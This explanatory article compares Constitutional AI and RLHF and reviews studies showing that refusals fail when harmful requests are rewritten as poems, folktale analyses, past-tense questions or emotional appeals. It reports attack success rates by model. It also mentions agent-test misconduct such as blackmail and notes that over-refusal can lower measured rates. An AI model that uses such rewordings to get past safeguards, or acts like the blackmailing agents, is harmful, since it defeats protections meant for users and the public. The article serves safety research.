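Labels cover only the prompts in the training set, however accurate and easy to produce they are, so refusals learned from plain prompts may fail to extend to verse, just as under RLHF. A large share of the prompts are written by a model, but these probably stay close to the human-written ones and so do little to reduce this risk. This seems to be the most serious of the objections to the original version of the method, and it is also the easiest to fix.

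The labelling model may itself be sensitive to style. Human labellers make mistakes too, but different people tend to make different ones, and some of these cancel out. A single labelling model can make the same mistake in every comparison of a certain kind. If it tends to read verse as harmless, it will repeatedly prefer the recipe to the refusal, and the reward model will learn that error. Drawing principles at random won't correct this, because the same labelling model applies all of them, although the researchers found that mixing principles made the reward model's scores more robust.

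Indirect evidence supports this worry. Eiras and colleagues found that judge models, which do much the same job as a labelling model, missed more harmful replies when the style of the replies changed. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples for their agent scenarios by reward model score, but this worked even worse than having a language model check that the assistant had behaved well. They believe the reward model was poorly calibrated for that setting. It is a reasonable inference that an unfamiliar style may cause the same problem, and a developer could easily test this by having the labelling model compare the same two replies to a request written once in prose and once as a poem.

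Once training ends, the model also doesn't have to check whether a principle applies. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original method doesn't train a model to criticise and revise when it answers a user. The model writes its reply one word at a time, according to what training made likely. If the couplet doesn't trigger a refusal in the first few words, no later step requires the model to reread its draft and notice the oven temperature.

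A model can learn an explanation as a formula, which weakens the argument from reasons. The researchers saw something like this when they trained for too long. The models became overly harsh or added stock phrases to their replies to most harmful prompts, such as telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". That phrase would fit any request as well as "I can't answer that" does. Only an explanation specific to the request shows that the model identified the harm, and even then the model may have decided to refuse before it came up with the reason.

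The arguments in favour mostly describe what a developer could do with the method, while the objections describe how Anthropic used it in 2022, so the two are compatible. A developer could have a model write harmful requests in many styles, check the labels in each style and train on the results, which would be cheaper with Constitutional AI than with RLHF. A developer that used only plain prompts would have little reason to expect better results on verse with either method.

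### The current constitution

Anthropic has changed its training considerably since 2022. It began using Constitutional AI to train its Claude models in 2023. In an early post on Claude's constitution, Anthropic presented the method as a way to give a model explicit values rather than implicit ones from large-scale human feedback. That constitution was a list of separate principles, which Anthropic replaced in January 2026 with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it describes. According to the announcement, Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data: material that teaches the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies. The replies and rankings clearly correspond to the two stages of the original method.

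*Claude's Constitution* defends the change partly on the belief that good judgement combined with a few well-understood rules tends to generalise better than unexplained rules. It gives the example of a model that learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the user. The model might conclude that it is the kind of system that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and behave accordingly elsewhere. The document also aims for Claude's values to stay the same whether it is helping with creative writing or a technical problem. It presents these points as beliefs and aims, not as measurements.

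*Teaching Claude Why* describes one training pipeline in which the team divides the constitution into sections and has Claude write conversations where a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude drafts a reply, then rewrites it using the relevant section. Training on this dataset of 3 million tokens (word fragments) reduced misconduct in the agent scenarios as much as training on a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. Most of the reduction came from the rewriting, without which the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

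The team also trains models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, both written to resemble pretraining text. In one experiment, a large collection of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This training comes before ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and its benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. In related work with Anthropic, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents describing intended behaviour. If that applies to refusals, models trained on the same set of plain harmful prompts could learn to refuse a broader or narrower range of requests, depending on their earlier training documents.

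Kutasov and colleagues also found a gap in training coverage much like the one that style might expose. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, almost all the harmlessness data consisted of chats, and the training generalized poorly to tasks involving software tools. The team later added tool descriptions to some of the training chats and varied the developer's background instructions, while leaving the users' requests unchanged. The models then improved faster on the agent scenarios, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Varying the wording of requests might also help, but this experiment can't confirm it because the requests stayed the same.

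Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but it still uses RLHF. Most of the data used to train the Claude 4 models to be helpful, honest and harmless was standard RLHF data from chats, and *Teaching Claude Why* mentions a reward model that the company uses for RLHF. Because current Claude models are trained with RLHF, Constitutional AI and several newer methods, their responses to harmful requests written as poems are weak evidence about the procedure that Anthropic published in 2022.

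## How often refusals fail when the wording changes

Many models released in 2024 and 2025 refused harmful requests written in plain prose but answered them when they were reworded in another style. Rewriting requests as verse raised the average attack success rate across 25 models from about 8% to 43%. Past-tense questions worked even more often on some models, while ordinary paraphrases made little difference on average. Some of the best-known figures come from models well out of date.

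### Verse

Bisconti and colleagues tested verse in two ways on models from nine developers. First, they handwrote 20 poems in English and Italian that ask for help with cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation or AI systems that evade human control. Each poem sketches a scene and ends with an explicit instruction. Every model answered each poem once, and on average 62% of the replies were unsafe. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

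It is hard to know how much of that 62% is due to the verse, because Bisconti and colleagues don't report how often the models answered the same 20 requests in prose. They also call the poems their "top 20", so they may have picked the most effective ones from a larger set. With only 20 replies per model, small differences between models mean little. A model that fails on two poems scores 10%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%.

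Outsiders can't inspect the poems either, because the team withheld them for safety reasons and published only a harmless stand-in about a baker and a layered cake. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that the team should release its data.

The second experiment has a proper baseline because every model answered both the prose and the poem version of each prompt. The 1,200 prose prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. DeepSeek-R1 turned them into poems, using five of the hand-written poems as examples of style. Each model answered each version once, which produced about 60,000 replies. The attack success rate (ASR) was 8.08% for the prose and 43.07% for the poems.

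The table shows the average ASR across each developer's models. The last column averages the published results for individual models on the hand-written poems.

| Developer | Models | Prose prompts | Same prompts as poems | Hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 9.9% | 72.0% | 92% |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 21.9% | 70.7% | 87% |
| Google | 3 | 8.9% | 65.8% | 88% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2 | 6.3% | 62.2% | 80% |
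| Moonshot AI | 2 | 6.1% | 52.2% | 75% |
| Meta | 2 | 8.3% | 46.5% | 70% |
| xAI | 2 | 11.9% | 35.0% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 5 | 1.8% | 8.7% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2.1% | 5.2% | 30% |
| All models | 25 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 62% |

The increase in ASR on prompts converted to poems ranges from 3 percentage points for Anthropic to 62 for DeepSeek, but developers differ in too many ways for this ranking to show which training method works best. Models from the same company also differ. OpenAI's three GPT-5 models had ASRs between 1.5% and 6.1% on these poems, while gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download, had an ASR of 23.3%.

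Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refused the hand-written poems much less often than the machine-converted ones. The hand-written poems may be better crafted, or they may contain requests that these models refuse less reliably. Either way, a low failure rate on machine-converted poems is weak evidence that a model would refuse a harmful request in a poem by a skilled writer.

Bisconti and colleagues conclude that verse weakens refusals in every model family they tested, which is true of the developers' averages but not of every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave about 27 unsafe replies to the 1,200 prose prompts and about 7 to the poems. GPT-5 nano was almost unaffected, with about 10 unsafe replies to the prose and 18 to the poems.

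Verse raised the average ASR for all 12 types of harm in the benchmark. The largest increase was for privacy violations, from 8.1% to 52.8%, and the smallest was for sexual content, from 11.9% to 36.5%. For weapons capable of mass harm, the ASR went from 6.8% to 45.1%. Bisconti and colleagues infer that verse interferes with refusal in general, not just with a filter for one subject. The results fit that explanation, though averages across 25 models could hide a model that is especially weak in one area.

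The hand-written poems show larger differences. The six about cyberattacks succeeded 78% of the time on average, and the three about manipulation 44%. But each request appeared in only one poem, so these gaps may reflect the quality of the writing as much as the request.

A developer's smaller models tend to refuse more poems than its larger ones, but the tendency is weaker than Bisconti and colleagues suggest. The GPT-5 models fit the pattern, with attack success rates on the converted poems of 1.5% for nano, 3.7% for mini and 6.1% for the full model. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did better than Anthropic's larger models. But gpt-oss-20b did much worse than gpt-oss-120b (23.3% against 8.9%), and Qwen3-32B did worse than the larger Qwen3-Max (69.1% against 55.4%). Meta's smaller Llama 4 model did slightly worse than its larger one, and the three Gemini 2.5 models were within about two points of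 each other. Any theory that small models are safer because they miss the point of a metaphor would have to account for these exceptions.

Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A single model wrote all the converted poems from one set of instructions, so other poems might give different rates. They tested only single messages, in two languages, with each developer's default settings, and didn't examine extra filters that a company might add to a model. They also didn't isolate which feature of poetry, such as metre or metaphor, affects refusals.

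It is doubtful that their success rates are a lower bound, although they think this is likely because they labelled replies conservatively. Their criteria for an unsafe reply include "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request", which a reply could meet without giving any useful detail. The three judge models were also among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the converted poems. A majority vote limits the influence of any one judge, but independent judges would have been better.

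The team also compares verse with MLCommons's collection of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They report that the jailbreaks raised the attack success rate from 20% to 40%, though elsewhere they put the increase at roughly 10% to 20%. MLCommons used a different evaluation system, so the comparison can't show that verse works better than specialised jailbreaks.

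### Folktales

*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested a more elaborate literary disguise on the same 25 models and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The team wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories containing harmful material and asked the models to analyse each plot using the approach of Vladimir Propp, a folklorist who argued that Russian folktales share a fixed sequence of plot functions.

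The average attack success rate was 71.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate at 33%, and Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout had the highest at 94%. GPT-5 nano, which had not given an unsafe reply to any of the 20 hand-written poems, reached 38%.

These results don't isolate the effect of storytelling, because the prompts also gave the model a new task, and the team didn't test the requests in plain prose or the stories without the analysis. The stories already contained the harmful procedures that the models were supposed to reconstruct, so some unsafe replies may have reorganised information from the prompt without adding much to it. A model should still decline to do that, but it is a different failure from supplying a dangerous method that the user didn't have.

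The team attributes the poems' success mainly to mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. They think the stories also set a legitimate-looking goal, literary analysis, against the goal of refusing. Testing the same stories with a harmless question about the plot, or the same analysis of a plain text, would help separate the two explanations.

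The ranking of harm types also changed. Manipulation prompts succeeded least often among the hand-written poems but most often among the stories, at 95%. Cyberattacks followed at 90%, then chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at 52% and loss of control over AI at 46%. The team labels this breakdown as covering only the ten most effective prompts but gives it the same overall rate, 71.3%, as the full set of 40, so it is unclear which stories these figures describe.

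### Past and future tense

In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already got past refusals with a much smaller change of wording, which was to turn harmful requests into questions about the past. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and allowed up to 20 attempts per request, each with a new wording. They then repeated the experiment with questions about the future.

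The table gives results for three of the eight models in the main test. The rule-based judge looks for stock refusal phrases, while the other two judges are language models.

| Model | Form of request | GPT-4 judge | Llama-3 70B judge | Rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 1% | 1% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Past tense | 88% | 65% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | Future tense | 61% | 47% | 52% |
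| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Past tense | 53% | 25% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Future tense | 5% | 1% | 26% |
| Llama-3 8B | Direct | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Llama-3 8B | Past tense | 27% | 9% | 32% |
| Llama-3 8B | Future tense | 11% | 6% | 13% |

By all three judges' scores, the past tense made each model much less safe, and the models rank in the same order. The size of the effect varies by judge. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the GPT-4 judge counted more than twice as many successes as the Llama-3 judge. The rule-based judge is probably the least reliable, since a reply can be harmless without containing a stock refusal. On direct requests to GPT-4o mini, it recorded a 34% success rate, while the other two recorded 1%.

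Llama-3 8B's lower rates than GPT-4o's may come partly from its background instructions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave it instructions designed to encourage refusal, while the other models had their default instructions.

Future-tense rewrites were less effective than past-tense rewrites on all eight models, according to the GPT-4 judge. Both kinds of rewrite are questions, so replacing a command with a question can't explain the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models may treat historical questions as more innocent. They didn't test either explanation.

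Klerings and colleagues found that the past tense has a separate effect, but it can be small. The small Gemma-2 model they tested gave harmful answers to 11 of 100 requests phrased as present-tense questions, 12 as future-tense questions and 17 as past-tense questions. They also tested 16 open models with ten attempts per request, and hypothetical phrasing was the most effective form at getting harmful answers from every model. If safety training includes many hypothetical requests, it didn't protect these models.

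### Why some requests resist

Repeated attempts alone don't explain the past-tense result, since 57% of the requests succeeded against GPT-4o on the first attempt. But difficulty varied a lot between requests, and some kept failing.

If every request had the same 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, only one or two of the 100 would have failed all of the first five attempts, yet 12 failed all 20. A chance of about 10% would explain those 12, but then only about 10 requests would have succeeded on the first attempt, instead of the 57 that did.

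The simplest mixture that fits both figures has 88 requests that succeed about 65% of the time and 12 that never do, though the real success rates surely vary more. A request with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail 20 times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the 12 might have succeeded with more attempts. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion made 100 attempts on each of 50 requests from another test set, every request succeeded at least once against GPT-4o.

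On most models, past-tense questions got past refusals almost every time for hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions, but less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think requests in the second group contain more conspicuous words, which a model can recognise in any tense. Rewriting requests as verse also had its smallest effect on sexual content, which fits this explanation.

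Rewording requests in the past tense also worked less often when they were very specific, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event. This may be because a question about the past is a natural way to ask for general knowledge, but not for a new piece of writing. The cake request from earlier would be an easy case, since "How did people bake layer cakes?" invites a recipe. A request for a birthday poem about one particular cake would be harder to turn into a question about the past.

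### Emotional tone

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested whether the tone of a request could have a similar effect. They rewrote 512 harmful prompts from three collections in 11 tones, from polite to threatening. For one set, they inserted the original instruction into a fixed template, and for the other, GPT-4.1 rewrote the whole prompt more naturally. They tested 16 models and used GPT-4.1 to judge the replies.

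Panda and Rai report that tone increased the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points. The largest increase was for Llama 3.2 3B on HarmBench, from 7% with the original wording to 64.5% with the natural rewrites. They don't explain how they combined the 11 tones, but they seem to have counted a request as a success if any tone worked, because the natural rewrites of HarmBench average about 36% across models while no single tone exceeds 14%. That would give the rewrites 11 chances to succeed and the original wording only one, so the 57 points should not be taken as the effect of a particular tone.

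The results for individual tones are more informative. The second column of percentages counts only unsafe replies to requests that the model handled safely in their original wording. The first row averages the published results for the 16 models.

| Tone | HarmBench: unsafe replies | HarmBench: newly unsafe | MultiJail: unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 10.4% | – | 4.9% |
| Curious | 13.8% | 9.0% | 6.9% |
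| Fearful | 13.2% | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| Compassionate | 12.2% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| Sad | 9.8% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| Polite | 7.8% | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| Flattering | 7.3% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Desperate | 4.7% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Angry | 4.4% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Threatening | 2.8% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Scolding | 2.7% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.7% |

Curiosity, fear and compassion were the tones most effective at drawing unsafe replies on both collections. If the rows are directly comparable, even these raised the average only slightly, and hostile tones made models safer than the original wording did. A fearful tone changed replies from safe to unsafe for 9.7% of HarmBench requests, and from unsafe to safe for about 7%.

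The comparison with the original wording is uncertain, however. On the third collection, JailbreakHub, the original prompts succeeded 32% of the time, while the rewrites in each tone succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time. The rewrites may have removed tricks that made the originals work, or Panda and Rai may have calculated the two sets of figures differently. The ranking of the tones doesn't depend on this comparison.

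Panda and Rai attribute the ranking to what models learn from ordinary text. People who sound curious, kind or frightened usually have innocent reasons for asking and usually get help, so models learn to respond to them cooperatively. Angry or threatening messages have the opposite associations and resemble the overt abuse that safety training aims to block, so their tone is a further sign of bad intent.

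That account is plausible but incomplete, because a desperate plea also signals vulnerability and did hardly better than anger. Perhaps begging looks like an attempt to apply pressure, whereas fear and compassion suggest that the user wants to prevent harm. Sentence form may also explain some of the difference between tones, since it is hard to sound curious without asking a question, and questions draw more harmful answers than commands even without emotion.

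A rewrite can also soften the request itself. To make the cake command sound fearful, someone could add "I'm terrified about tonight's party" before it and leave the command unchanged. Or they could write "I'm so worried about dessert, could you help me understand how it all comes together?" The second version sounds more natural, but it no longer mentions a cake or asks for instructions. Panda and Rai's natural rewrites were more effective than their templates on HarmBench, at about 36% against 20%, as one would expect if softer wording contributed to their success.

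In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed this complication by keeping each request intact and adding a statement of distress before it. The rate of harmful answers barely changed, staying at 0% for Llama 3.1 8B and rising from 0% to 0.5% for Qwen3-8B.

The user's distress made both models less helpful. The share of harmless requests that Qwen3-8B failed to answer rose from 5.7% to 22.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 18.2% to 21.4%. These failures include replies that comforted the user but ignored the question. Only two small models were tested, but the result suggests that emotion alone may weaken refusals less than the changes of wording that come with it.

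Panda and Rai compared their judge's verdicts with human labels on 400 replies. The judge missed an unsafe reply in 6% of cases and wrongly flagged a safe one in 1.5%. But all 400 were replies to prompts in their original wording, so the check didn't measure the judge's accuracy on replies to reworded prompts. If a frightened user tends to get a gentler reply, for example, the judge might be more or less accurate on it.

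### Ordinary rewording

Some changes of wording make unsafe replies less common. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested 370 harmful requests on five models. They paraphrased each request by translating it into another language and back, and separately had a model turn it into an indirect or hypothetical question. For GPT-4o, the rate of unsafe replies was 5.4% with the standard wording, 7.0% with paraphrases and 6.2% with indirect questions. For DeepSeek-V3, both rewrites lowered the rate, and indirect questions reduced it from 18.9% to 6.8%.

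GPT-4o's 6.2% is far below the 57% for past-tense questions on the first attempt. The studies used different requests and judges, and Zhou and colleagues cut replies off after 256 tokens, which may have removed some harmful detail. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the past tense does more than make a request indirect.

The steady averages also hide changes in the replies to individual requests. Zhou and colleagues tested two further rewrites, one in Chinese and one that mixed Chinese with English. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of all requests got a safe reply in the standard wording but an unsafe reply in at least one of the four rewrites. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because when the researchers sent the standard wording to two of the models five times at minimum randomness, no request that had received a safe reply later received an unsafe one.

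The same instability affected harmless requests. Between 6% and 18% of 250 harmless prompts were answered in the standard wording but refused in at least one rewrite. A benchmark that uses a single wording could therefore give the right average refusal rate and still be wrong about which requests a model will refuse.

### Which figures are out of date

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The past-tense rates for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3 8B describe models from 2024, so they are evidence of how refusals can fail, but not estimates for current systems. The same goes for most of the models in Panda and Rai's test. The results on verse cover models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and developers have replaced many of these too.

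The folktale test allows a limited comparison between model generations. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest Google model tested, had an ASR of 82%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 86%. Developers also test newer models themselves, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has a section on jailbreaks. But these results can update the figures for verse, tense or tone only if developers report each style separately.

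A newer model may resist a published attack and still fail on a different one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested an older method that adds a string of optimised, mostly meaningless characters to a request. According to the Llama-3 judge, it succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but 1% of the time on the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense questions also succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but 65% of the time on GPT-4o.

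## What differences between developers' models show about training methods

Bisconti and colleagues conclude that poetic prompts made models less safe whether they were trained with RLHF, Constitutional AI or a mix of methods. Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, repeats the claim but adds no new measurements. If the claim is right, neither method reliably teaches refusals that hold up in verse. But Bisconti and colleagues group the models by developer and don't specify which training method produced which model. At one point they list "large open-weight systems" alongside RLHF and Constitutional AI, although "open-weight" describes how a model is released, not how it is trained.

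### Which developers use which methods

RLHF and Constitutional AI overlap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats Constitutional AI as a source of synthetic data for RLHF, and Anthropic still uses human comparisons, so Claude models belong in both categories.

OpenAI started with RLHF and has since added rule-based rewards. It has also trained models to reason about written safety rules and used safe-completion training, which rewards a model for giving as much help as is safe. Rule-based rewards are close to Constitutional AI because both use a language model to judge replies against written standards.

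According to *Large Language Model Safety*, a survey by Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024), Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen2 also use approaches similar to Constitutional AI. The developers' own reports only partly support this and describe older models than the ones that answered the poems.

For the first Gemini models, Google collected harmful requests covering about 20 types of harm. A language model then revised replies to them and chose between candidates, using versions of Google's content policy as constitutions. In *Gemini* (2023), Google calls this recipe "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI. Google also used replies collected from people, then applied RLHF with comparisons made specifically for safety. Bisconti and colleagues tested a later generation of Gemini models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that combines a reward model trained on human preferences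 with a critic, which is a language model that grades replies against written rubrics.

For Qwen2, Alibaba's team compiled principles to follow and to avoid, and had language models write replies that followed or broke them. A rule against cake recipes, for example, would produce a refusal and a recipe, and the refusal would be known to be better without anyone comparing the two. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) lists this method as one of several sources of data, alongside human rankings. The team trained on the resulting pairs with DPO.

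The Qwen models that answered the poems were Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Max. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which predates Qwen3-Max, describes rewards based on fixed rules, on reference answers and on a reward model trained on human preferences. Its account of post-training mentions neither a constitution nor a separate safety stage. Qwen3-32B still very probably had some safety training, because it gave unsafe replies to only 9.7% of the harmful prose prompts.

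DeepSeek also used written guidelines to label replies to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe, then trained a safety reward model on those labels (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Another DeepSeek model compared replies for helpfulness, which people did in Anthropic's original method. The published formula for the safety reward takes only the reply as input, so the wording of a request should not have affected the score. But if the training prompts included no poems, the model would still have had no training on them, however accurate the scores were.

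The table sets these methods beside the results on the machine-converted poems.

| Models | Methods the developer has described | Unsafe replies to converted poems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 family (OpenAI) | RLHF, rule-based rewards, reasoning about written rules, safe completions | 3.8% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | RLHF, Constitutional AI, newer methods based on a longer constitution | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Human preferences and a critic with written rubrics | 65.8% |
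| DeepSeek-R1 | Safety labels based on written guidelines, helpfulness comparisons by a model | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | Fixed rules, reference answers and human preferences | 69.1% |

Four of the five rows involve training with written standards for judging replies, and their failure rates range from very low to very high. So if Constitutional AI means any training with written principles, it doesn't distinguish the robust models from the fragile ones. If it means Anthropic's own procedure, only one company in the comparison uses it.

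Even these descriptions are incomplete. Shi and colleagues found that some companies publish no technical reports on their models, and that others' reports don't specifically discuss safety.

### What the rankings can rule out

On average, converting prompts into poems raised the ASR of Anthropic's models less than that of OpenAI's. However, OpenAI's average includes its two gpt-oss models, and without them OpenAI's models have the smaller increase. This makes it hard to credit Constitutional AI with the difference.

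| Models | Prose prompts | Converted poems | Hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three Claude models | 2.1% | 5.2% | 30% |
| OpenAI, three GPT-5 models | 1.4% | 3.8% | 5% |
| OpenAI, two gpt-oss models | 2.4% | 16.1% | 58% |
| OpenAI, all five models | 1.8% | 8.7% | 26% |

The last column is based on only 20 replies to poems per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave two unsafe replies, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its true rate of unsafe replies runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave nine, for an interval of 23.1% to 68.5%.

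The two models probably differ, even though their intervals overlap. If they had the same true rate, a gap at least this wide would appear only about 3% of the time. Sonnet also did worse on the converted poems, with an ASR of 9.7% against Haiku's 0.6%. Two models from the same company can therefore differ by more than the Anthropic and OpenAI averages do.

Bisconti and colleagues overlook some of this variation. In their discussion they give the Claude family's rate of unsafe replies to the hand-written poems as 45–55%, but their results for the three models are 10%, 35% and 45%. The 55% appears to be the share of Sonnet's replies that were safe.

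Haiku's results also contradict the claim that all the models became less safe. Its unsafe replies fell from about 27 to 7 when the requests were in verse. If verse made no difference, chance would produce a drop like this less than once in a thousand experiments. Haiku can still give an unsafe reply to a request in verse, as it did twice on the hand-written set.

Still, the results rule out some strong claims about either method. Constitutional AI, at least as part of Anthropic's recent training, doesn't guarantee refusals that are robust to verse. Sonnet gave about 25 unsafe replies to 1,200 requests in prose and about 116 when the same requests were converted to verse. Training built on RLHF can produce refusals that mostly hold up in verse, since the GPT-5 models gave unsafe replies to fewer than 4% of the converted requests.

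The rankings can't show whether one method is better or the two are equally good, because developers that use different methods also differ in other ways. Each model answered enough prompts to show how often it fails on them. But the models came from only nine developers, and testing them on more poems would not separate the effect of a developer's method from the effect of its data.

Models' rankings also change with the style of the question. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, Llama-3 8B resisted past-tense questions better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude resisted future-tense questions better according to the GPT-4 judge's scores. Llama-3 was also given extra instructions to refuse, so even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of training.

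Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that OpenAI probably aligned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in the same way, because past-tense questions succeeded against them at similar rates, 88% and 83%. That is plausible for two models from one company, but the rates add little support, since Phi-3-Mini, which Microsoft developed, had a rate of 82%.

### Other explanations for the gaps

The amount of safety training is one obvious factor that may explain differences between developers' models. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes extra reinforcement learning for a small model, Qwen3-4B, in which a safety classifier helped to score the replies. The model's safety score rose from about 60 to over 97, so more training could fix its original weakness without a switch to Constitutional AI. However, the paper doesn't report separate scores for requests in verse.

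The amount of safety training can't fully explain the differences between models, because models that refuse prose requests about equally well can differ greatly on verse. Qwen3-Max gave unsafe replies to 2.9% of the prose prompts, close to Claude's average of 2.1%, but to 55.4% of the prompts converted to poems. Its safety training therefore carried over poorly from prose to verse.

The variety of the training data may matter more than the method. Google ran into a similar problem with the first Gemini models. Safety examples containing only text were ineffective for harmful requests that combined text and images, so the company made separate examples for those. A model trained on many disguised or literary requests might do well on the poems with either method. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the data.

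Model size has no consistent effect among models from the same developer, so it can't explain the ranking. Whether a model reasons before answering doesn't reliably predict its ASR either. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had an ASR of 64.7% on the converted poems, compared with 39.0% for a version that reasons before answering. But Magistral, the Mistral model built for reasoning, had the highest ASR of the three Mistral models, at 77.2%.

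System prompts, the background instructions given to a model, probably matter less here. Bisconti and colleagues added none of their own, so the instructions that companies write for their chat apps shouldn't have affected the results. A company could still add instructions inside its service that the researchers couldn't see.

A developer can also get a low ASR by making its models more likely to refuse any unusual request. When Alibaba's team rewarded Qwen3-4B only for safety, the model became almost perfectly safe, but largely by refusing at an extremely high rate, so the team had to penalise excessive refusals. The low ASRs for Claude and GPT-5 could partly reflect such over-refusal, and checking this would require results on harmless poems.

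The choice of judges in the poetry experiment may favour some developers. The judges came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. OpenAI's judge might share OpenAI's view of what counts as harmful, which would help OpenAI's models in borderline cases. Bisconti and colleagues checked the judges against human labels, but they don't break down the agreement by developer, so the check can't rule this out. Queiroz points out that nobody has independently replicated the experiment.

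*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives an example in which changing the judge changes which model ranks as safest. The experiment tested three models with PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past another's refusals. A fine-tuned classifier rated Llama 2 the least safe, with an attack success rate of 60%, against 44% for Vicuna and 34% for Qwen3-8B. A different judge, which scored answers on how specific and convincing they were, rated Llama 2 the safest, at 8%, against 34% for Vicuna and 20% for Qwen3-8B. Each rate is based on only 50 requests, and the two procedures may have picked different replies to score.

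The same work shows how much an attack's measured success rate can depend on the judge. Requests translated into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by a search for stock refusal phrases, but only 2.7% under the stricter judge. Many of the supposed successes were harmless. Of 50 Vicuna replies that the researchers inspected, 31 just translated the request back into English.

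The number of attempts can matter as much. On Vicuna, a method that rewrites requests beat a science-fiction template by 32 percentage points under the original settings. When the researchers gave the template more attempts and the rewriting method fewer, the template led by 50 points.

These problems make it especially risky to compare rates from different studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 53% on past-tense questions came from up to 20 attempts per request, judged by GPT-4. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 9.7% on converted poems came from one attempt per request, with different requests and judges. We can't infer from the difference whether Anthropic's training improved or whether verse is a weaker disguise than the past tense.

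### Filters outside the model

Many developers run separate filters that check what a user sends or what the model writes, so a refusal doesn't always come from the model's training. Shi and colleagues describe a classifier that Anthropic used with Claude 3 to flag requests that broke its usage policy. A flagged request triggered an instruction for Claude to respond more carefully, and in serious cases Claude could not respond at all. From the outside, a refusal prompted by such an instruction would look the same as one the model learned in training.

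Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers differ from Constitutional AI, although both use written principles to generate training data. Constitutional AI trains the model that answers users, whereas the classifiers are separate models that screen the conversation and block harmful content without changing that model.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built these classifiers, starting with a constitution that lists forbidden and permitted content. For the developer who wants no cake recipes, the forbidden list might include quantities and oven temperatures, and the permitted list the history of cake. Anthropic then uses a language model trained only to be helpful to write requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. The team varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques.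 It also has a model invent new attacks.

Two classifiers are trained on the results. The input classifier checks the user's request. The output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it and, after each word or part of a word, estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the reply stops. A couplet about golden layers might therefore get past both the input classifier and the model's own refusal training, but the output classifier could still stop the reply when the ingredients begin to appear.

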